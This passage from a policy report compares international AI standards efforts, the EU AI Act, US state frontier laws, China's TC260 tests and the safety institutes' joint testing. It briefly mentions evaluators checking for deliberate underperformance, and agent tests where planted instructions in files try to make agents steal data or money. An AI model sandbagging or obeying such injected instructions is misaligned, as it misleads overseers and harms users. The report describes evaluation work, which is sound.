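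The low rating for SC 42's expertise is also questionable, because the experts who write the committee's drafts may know far more about AI than the national bodies that nominate them. Fort then suggests that SC 42 develop shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which is an odd choice given that she considers it the least expert group. NIST, whose list of priorities she cites, thought interpretability needed more basic research before anyone standardised it.

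*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, cites research by Nora von Ingersleben-Seip on AI standards. She found that American and Chinese technical experts readily worked together in standards organisations, while governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international bodies. This supports Fort's decision to give the US–China talks a practical subject such as incident response, but it also suggests that moving technical work from SC 42 to talks between governments could make cooperation harder.

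Fort treats the criteria as in tension. This is mostly right for speed and wide participation, because every additional government can raise another objection. *International AI Institutions* describes a common worry that large groups reach only a "lowest-common-denominator" agreement, and the opposing worry that a regime without China would be fractured and ineffective.

However, a larger membership does not have to reduce expertise. Fort rates expertise high wherever the institutes would do the drafting and low where they would only advise, so the rating depends mostly on who does the technical work. Governments could improve SC 42's expertise by sending institute staff to its working groups, without excluding any country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, already does something similar by using technical panels to draw on the industry's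 knowledge.

Countries can also work in stages. Fort proposes that the Seoul group submit its standards to SC 42. The group would produce a first version quickly, and international approval would follow. But China and other countries would still have to vote on a text they had not helped to write, and they might raise the issues that the smaller group had deliberately left out.

The weakest part of Fort's argument is the hope that the institutes could coordinate everything. The institutes had different jobs, and each government could change its own institute's job at any time. A British expert might have the technical knowledge but no mandate to negotiate standards. The EU's AI Office had a direct interest in standards that fitted the AI Act, but the EU is not a member of SC 42. Kenya's membership made the Network less of a rich countries' club, but China was still not a member.

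The three roles could also conflict. Fort wrote that experts in an ISO working group should set national interests aside, but in talks with China the same institute would have to represent its government. At the Network's founding meeting, the Commerce Department announced that the American institute would lead a national security task force that included the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. One of the task force's aims was to prevent adversaries from misusing American AI. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to doubt that the institute was a neutral guardian of international standards, and American officials might not want it to share its best tests.

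### Certifying countries, on the model of civil aviation

None of Fort's groups could compel a country to apply its standards. Several other proposals would create a stronger international body to address this problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. *International AI Institutions* notes that such a body might not update its standards fast enough and that countries might see little reason to join.

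*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to give states a reason to comply with standards. Its main example is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum standards, audits each country's system for overseeing aviation and publishes the results. ICAO does not ground aircraft itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the standards. Chinese law recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and China, though rivals, therefore enforce the same standards through their own laws.

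Under the proposal, an International AI Organization would write standards with national regulators and companies. It would then certify *countries* that had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country would require licences to develop or deploy models trained with more than a set amount of computation, to run a company that trains such models, and to operate a large data centre. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

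Certified countries would enforce the standards by refusing imports made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that ignored violations elsewhere would risk losing its own certificate. Governments are normally tempted to leave enforcement to others, but this condition would make enforcement the default, and they would have to act together to avoid it.

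The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses countries' laws in a similar way, and its record is somewhat encouraging. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But a country can pass the right laws without reducing money laundering much, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

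AI is harder to police at a border than aviation. An airline has to land its planes in the countries it serves, but a manufacturer could use an uncertified model to design a product without leaving any visible sign. The proposal also assumes that the leading countries will license frontier AI at home. If one of the largest markets left the scheme, others might follow. The import restrictions might also have to pass a necessity test under WTO rules.

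Secrecy is another difficulty. National regulators would inspect their own companies, which should keep most trade secrets within the country. But the people who write the standards need up-to-date technical knowledge. To set a limit on computation, for example, they need to know how much a developer can now achieve with a given amount. A government could recommend a limit without explaining why, but Trager and colleagues expect other countries would find an unexplained limit less persuasive.

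### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, develops safeguards for nuclear technology, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed a similar authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. This model differs from the aviation model mainly in that the agency would examine companies and data centres directly rather than rely on national regulators.

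Belfield's proposal starts with the safety institutes. If the institutes agreed on the steps for a particular evaluation and their governments adopted them at home, those steps would already be a standard. An International AI Agency would develop such standards into common safeguards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would enforce the safeguards by denying advanced AI chips to countries that did not comply.

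Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. A common objection to the comparison is that AI is software that people can copy, while nuclear material is physical. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires enormous data centres and chips that few companies can make. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

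This is a good answer for training, but it helps little once a model exists. Someone who steals a trained model can run it with far less computing power than its developer used to create it. Belfield also accepts that his proposals would be much less appealing if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed or developers could spread training across many sites.

Even people who favour strong international bodies disagree on which models to cover. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ calculations as an example of a threshold for licensing, while Belfield uses 10²⁶, a hundred times more. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so only the lower threshold would include it. Both proposals allow the threshold to change over time, so somebody would need the authority to change it.

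The political objections are more serious. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspects countries that do not have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would mainly need to inspect the most advanced countries, including the United States and China, and both would worry about inspectors learning their companies' secrets. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but Trager and colleagues consider that process too political and too slow for AI. An article in Lawfare describes well-documented difficulties at the IAEA and another inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, citing cases in Iran, Syria and Russia.

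Chip controls would avoid the Security Council, but they work best against countries that depend on imported chips and can still buy them. American export controls already restricted China's access to advanced chips when Belfield wrote. To win China's cooperation, the countries that control the supply would probably have to offer to restore some of that access.

### An allied partnership

Belfield also considers a way for governments to control frontier AI by building it. The United States, its allies and leading Western companies would pool their money and chips in a joint project to train frontier models. The allies would include the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more receive more technology and earlier deliveries. He notes that the programme is also notorious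 for delays and cost overruns.

The partner governments and companies would set the safety rules for their own project and could enforce them by controlling the data centres, the chips and access to the finished models. They would not need an outside company to agree to an inspection. The rules would not bind China, and Belfield considers a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

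Belfield ranks the partnership above a private project or a purely national one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. Fort gives a similar group of countries a low rating for legitimacy, but she is comparing it with a body open to the whole world. Several democracies acting together may well have a better claim to make such decisions than one company or one government, but still have little authority over countries that had no part in them.

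Allies could cooperate on standards without building models together. Trager and colleagues discuss a club of aligned countries that would write its own standards. It could start sooner than a global organisation, and its members would share sensitive information more readily. However, other countries would be less likely to accept its standards or comply with them. They think such a club could exist alongside a global system, with basic standards for every country and stricter ones among allies.

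## Laws that bring their own standards, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three months before the safety institutes' Network first met. Its main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. They needed technical standards that no international body had written, so the EU ordered its own. China was already linking the launch of generative AI services to national safety requirements. In 2025 and 2026 California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models that leave developers to choose most of the standards themselves.

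### From a request to a presumption of compliance

The AI Act's *high-risk* category covers systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, but the Act leaves the technical detail to European standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into AI standards.

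The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and its reply to the Ombudsman describe the route:

1. The Commission requests standards for particular legal requirements. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request.
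2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings to point out conflicts with the Act, but they do not draft or vote.
3. National members comment and vote on each draft in an enquiry. Normally a second, formal vote follows.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard meets the Act's requirements. It uses its own staff for this, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials rehearsed the job on the existing drafts.
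5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act.
6. Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard complies with the law, and they have to prove otherwise if they disagree. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

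The presumption protects a company only for the requirements the standard covers, under the rule reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. A company that meets a standard on record-keeping still has to show that its data are good enough.

A missing standard can also change who checks a system. Most providers in areas such as hiring and education may assess their own systems. But a provider of a biometric system must use an outside body if there is no harmonised standard or equivalent Commission specification to apply.

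### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO's texts

The EU prefers international standards in principle, but the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts only if those texts fit the Act's definitions, aims and obligations, as well as "Union values and principles". JTC 21 had already turned down joint development with ISO and IEC for two key standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

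The European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up a management system, but says its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the EU AI Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, while the Commission wanted European standards to reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission therefore asked for a separate standard, which became EN 18286.

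This reasoning resembles the exception in Article 2.4 of the WTO's agreement. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse some of its records and procedures, but its certificate gives it no presumption of compliance in Europe.

### Missed deadlines and moved dates

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 to match the final Act. It set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks away, which the standards bodies also missed.

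That autumn CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures. The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that they postponed new proposals unrelated to the request and asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active. They also allowed publication without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but it may mean publishing a standard with a mistake that a national body has already found.

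EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to be cited in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated two days later, describes the other requested standards as still under development. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, 18 JTC 21 documents have been published and 35 are in preparation, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, neither of which helps a provider prove that a system complies.

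The delay was one reason for amending the Act. The Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties when the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have applied. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

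Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties may again apply before the standards are ready. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first new date.

Faster drafting has not settled who should have a say in the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. When it asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, Commission staff replied that they held no documents showing them. The Commission regards drafting as a private activity that it monitors, although the EU's highest court has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. On 27 November, the Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Governments outside the EU would have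 the same reason to ask who wrote a standard before relying on it.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards is specific to frontier models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which GPT-4 would exceed on Belfield's estimate. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

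A harmonised standard could give these developers a presumption of compliance, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It pointed them to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign that summer, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sets its own levels of acceptable risk rather than a single score that a model must reach, and tests the model against those levels before release. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

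The Code goes into more detail about evaluations than an ISO management standard does. Tests must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Developers must also make a serious effort to draw out a model's best performance, which is called *elicitation*. If attackers could give the model better tools or further training, testers should try to do the same. They should also consider whether the model is deliberately performing badly.

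Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. A developer may do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

The Code sets the general method for the cyber-misuse test but leaves the number of attempts, the tasks and the threshold to the developer. Two signatories could both run good tests and still use different thresholds. This flexibility lets methods improve without a new vote by national standards bodies, but it makes the results harder to compare.

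Even the organisational parts of the Code need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, and offers a checklist for assigning these responsibilities.

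The Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose model developers in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and any changes to their risk assessments. The newsletter also covers an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, argued that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

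The Act applies to companies, wherever they are based, that place models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It therefore covers American and Chinese developers, but their governments are not obliged to accept the AI Office's conclusions.

### American laws that start with the developer's own rules

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any, so one company could cite ISO/IEC 42001 while another relies mainly on practices that frontier developers have agreed among themselves.

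The framework must also explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces those risks, uses outside assessors and secures its models. Before releasing a new model, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments. California's attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary company policy enforceable without the state writing a technical standard, but the state can enforce less against a company that promises less.

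California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents and limits penalties to $1 million per violation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without strong outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

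The best defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to set the standards in law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench poor rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The evidence can then inform stricter rules.

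Ziosi and colleagues identify implementation decisions that California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. A vague framework would give officials little to verify, while a very detailed template could become a de facto standard. They also conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing companies. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, which suggests that few people have this expertise.

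New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws with some stricter duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

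The Illinois audits should show whether a company did what it promised. But auditors need criteria, and if they rely on each developer's framework for them, they may approve two companies with very different tolerances for risk, as auditors can under ISO/IEC 42001.

Federal law could replace some of this discretion with a regulator's judgment. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of them law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the regulator would decide:

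- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A regulator that can block a model has to decide which results justify blocking it, whereas the state laws leave that threshold to developers. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a company could still face a federal evaluation and an Illinois audit of the same model.

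### China's pass marks for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, human-like services and AI agents.

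The measures describe duties in general terms, and the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned those duties into tests. The first version of these tests, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks, including prohibited political content, discrimination and privacy violations. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. In a manual check, assessors draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

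Assessors also test which questions the model refuses. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" marks it as recommended, so it is formally voluntary. In practice, providers use it to prepare the assessment they submit for registration, and regulators run their own tests before approving the service. A Chinese company that ignored the standard would find it hard to launch a public chatbot.

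China's regime has the clearest pass marks of these, but they mostly concern what a model writes. A high score is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers such as deception and self-replication, but it set no pass mark for them. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could run a powerful model internally without registering it.

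### The regimes compared

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | US states | China: public generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting deadline | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York | No single AI deadline; general cyber rules allow 4 hours for larger incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
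| Evaluation duty | Show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements | Evaluate systemic risks before release, normally with outside evaluators | Assess catastrophic risks under the developer's published framework | Pass a security assessment before public launch |
| Who sets the standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Independent experts wrote the Code; developers choose tests and thresholds | Mostly the developer | TC260 |
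| Who checks | Often the provider; an outside body for some systems; national authorities after sale | The AI Office | State officials, and independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices |

Differences in deadlines are the easiest for a company to handle, because it can prepare one report and send it to each regulator on time. Evaluations are harder to combine. A Chinese content test, a European evaluation of systemic risk and a Californian assessment under the company's own framework may cover the same model but measure different things. There are ways to reuse evidence between regimes, but they cannot replace a test that no one has run.

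### How many countries can set standards?

Smaller countries rarely have the staff to build a regime like these. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led an assessment for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference of how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Published in November 2026, it covers countries including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Ethiopia. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and three have lower incomes.

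The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped under 22 indicators. They gave each country a tier for each indicator, from S at the top to D, but did not combine the tiers into a national score or publish a ranking. Laws and standards counted if they existed by 31 August 2026. If the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded a "no", which may disadvantage governments that publish little.

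For standard-setting, they asked whether a country:

- has published national AI standards, including exact copies of international ones;
- is a participating member of SC 42;
- has an AI certification or testing scheme;
- has issued, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024; and
- has published a standardisation plan.

A country needed all five for tier S, and the first two plus at least one other for tier A. About two-thirds of the countries reached one of these tiers, making standard-setting one of the strongest areas in the assessment. Fewer than 40% reached them on red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits, and only about a fifth did on reducing risks and controlling deployment.

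The result for standards is less impressive than it looks, because a government could reach tier A by adopting ISO's AI vocabulary, joining SC 42 and publishing a plan, without writing a safety test or employing anyone who could run one. The indicator also does not measure whether companies follow the standards or whether the standards cover frontier models. It shows that many countries can take part in standards work, which is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge a developer's claims.

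Qiao and colleagues found a larger gap in arrangements between countries. Fewer than 30% of the countries assessed reached the top two tiers on an indicator that combines mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Many governments can therefore adopt an AI standard at home without a settled way to decide whether to trust a foreign certificate.

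## The institutes turn to measurement, 2025 to 2026

Before relying on a foreign test report, a government needs reason to think that its own testers would have got the same result. In 2025 and 2026 the Network's members worked mostly on this problem. They ran tests together, looked for the causes when scores differed, and wrote down what they learned. They did not try to agree on the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

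### A name without "safety"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed within NIST and kept its role in standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

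The Network's members met in San Diego that December alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the Network changed its name too, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed. The United States, which had chaired the Network at its launch, hosted the meeting, and Britain took on a new role as coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. British ministers also expected better testing to build public trust, which would speed up adoption. NIST gave a more national reason, saying that American participation was meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would continue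 to advocate for US interests in the Network. Chinese officials reading this would be unlikely to see the Network as a neutral scientific body.

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* reports a change that mostly reflected what the technical staff were already doing. The members' first joint test, a year before the new name, was about method. There is some evidence that they also gave up a goal, since in 2024 they had suggested comparing a model's risk with a limit set in advance, and their later guidance does not cover how to interpret results. But later tests still covered fraud and cyberattacks.

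### Three joint tests

The Network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two agents for fraud and leaks, two models for cybersecurity, all anonymous |
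| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking | Agents' handling of fraud and private data; hacking |
| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leaks part |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, plus hacking tests | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

The November 2024 pilot produced the clearest account of why institutes get different results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the three lead institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. After exchanging code and reading one another's transcripts, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software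 extracted the model's final answer and in the limits they set on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. Each score was correct for the way the team had run the test. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering, given it stricter instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the British and Singaporean teams had used basic instructions.

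The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore put harmful and innocent-looking requests to the two models in ten languages, in five categories that included violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades. On average, the human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English.

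These averages make the AI grader look more reliable than it was. It disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 15.0% of the time in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed because the grader had passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Local law and custom also affected the human grades, so two countries can disagree about whether an answer is acceptable even when the prompt is translated perfectly. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some requests meant to test misuse no longer did.

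For the cybersecurity part, the members agreed on prompts at the start and all used the same software framework, Britain's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in the pilot.

### Agents are harder to grade

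The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful. In the second, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. The third kind was harmless tasks that an agent could handle unsafely, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

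The larger agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. A failure did not always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, could not operate the tools. France's institute concluded that a single overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret and that each kind of task needed its own rate.

The Farsi results show that the overall figure can be misleading. On the tasks involving private data, the smaller agent scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers found many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and suspected that the agent was worse at following the planted instructions rather than more careful. If they are right, the agent will become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improves.

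Automated grading also got worse. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and that the judges were usually more lenient. Each model had run only once in each language, so Seah and colleagues warned that a two-percentage-point difference amounted to about three tasks.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. With the standard prompt, one model solved 67.5% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark and 10.5% of those in the harder Cybench. A rule restricting any model that could solve half of "a set of hacking tasks" would therefore apply to this model if the regulator used Intercode, but not if it used Cybench.

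Faults in the tests also lowered scores. One Intercode task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found possible faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, although a more capable model might have worked around these faults.

The report on the exercise also contains an error. In the detailed analysis, Model E's success rate falls when testers raise the "temperature" setting, which makes output more random, while Model F's barely changes. The recommendations swap the two models, and UK AISI's public summary repeats the mistake, so a regulator who had only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

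### Who held the instruments

The most detailed criticism of the joint tests concerns who controlled them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya went from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and Kenya's graders worked from Singapore's guides. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is a wealthy country, so the division of work does not simply follow national income. The United States took no part in the third exercise.

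These records come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than the other members', and they don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role. Running everything on one platform also has the advantage of removing the differences that had spoiled the pilot. But if one institute runs a test and ten endorse it, the result still comes from a single run. For governments to accept each other's test results, some of them must be able to repeat a test and possibly get a different answer. Australia and Japan repeated parts of the second exercise themselves, and France and Korea ran variations in the third.

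Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They also point out that the AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya, the member best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the judges.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

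UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego discussions, which the Network published on 13 February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it, and make it transparent and in principle repeatable. Evaluators should choose deliberately between testing a model at its best and testing it in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their work, such as by reading transcripts, and estimate uncertainty. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and give headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. The members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

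None of this is controversial, but the pilot shows why the members wrote it down. A British reader who saw only the American reading score would not have known that it came from a carefully tuned prompt.

The open questions were harder:

- Should evaluations start from a *risk model*, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators test first when time and money are short?
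- Which methods and results should they share?
- How flexible should a template for evaluation reports be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including the tools and safeguards around the model?

By July, three members had published answers to some of these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. France advised evaluators with few resources to ask which decision the work would inform and to start with light tests. Canada argued for being open about aims and methods but withholding biological, chemical and cyber datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments.

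What members can safely share limits how far the Network can go. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by what would happen if it leaked. She thinks the British and American institutes can safely share general evaluation standards and software such as Inspect. She would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. For now, she would keep access to unreleased models and pre-release test results out of the Network, though close allies might exchange them. On this view, members can most easily standardise the parts of a cyber test that reveal least about whether a particular model is dangerous.

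### The July 2026 guide

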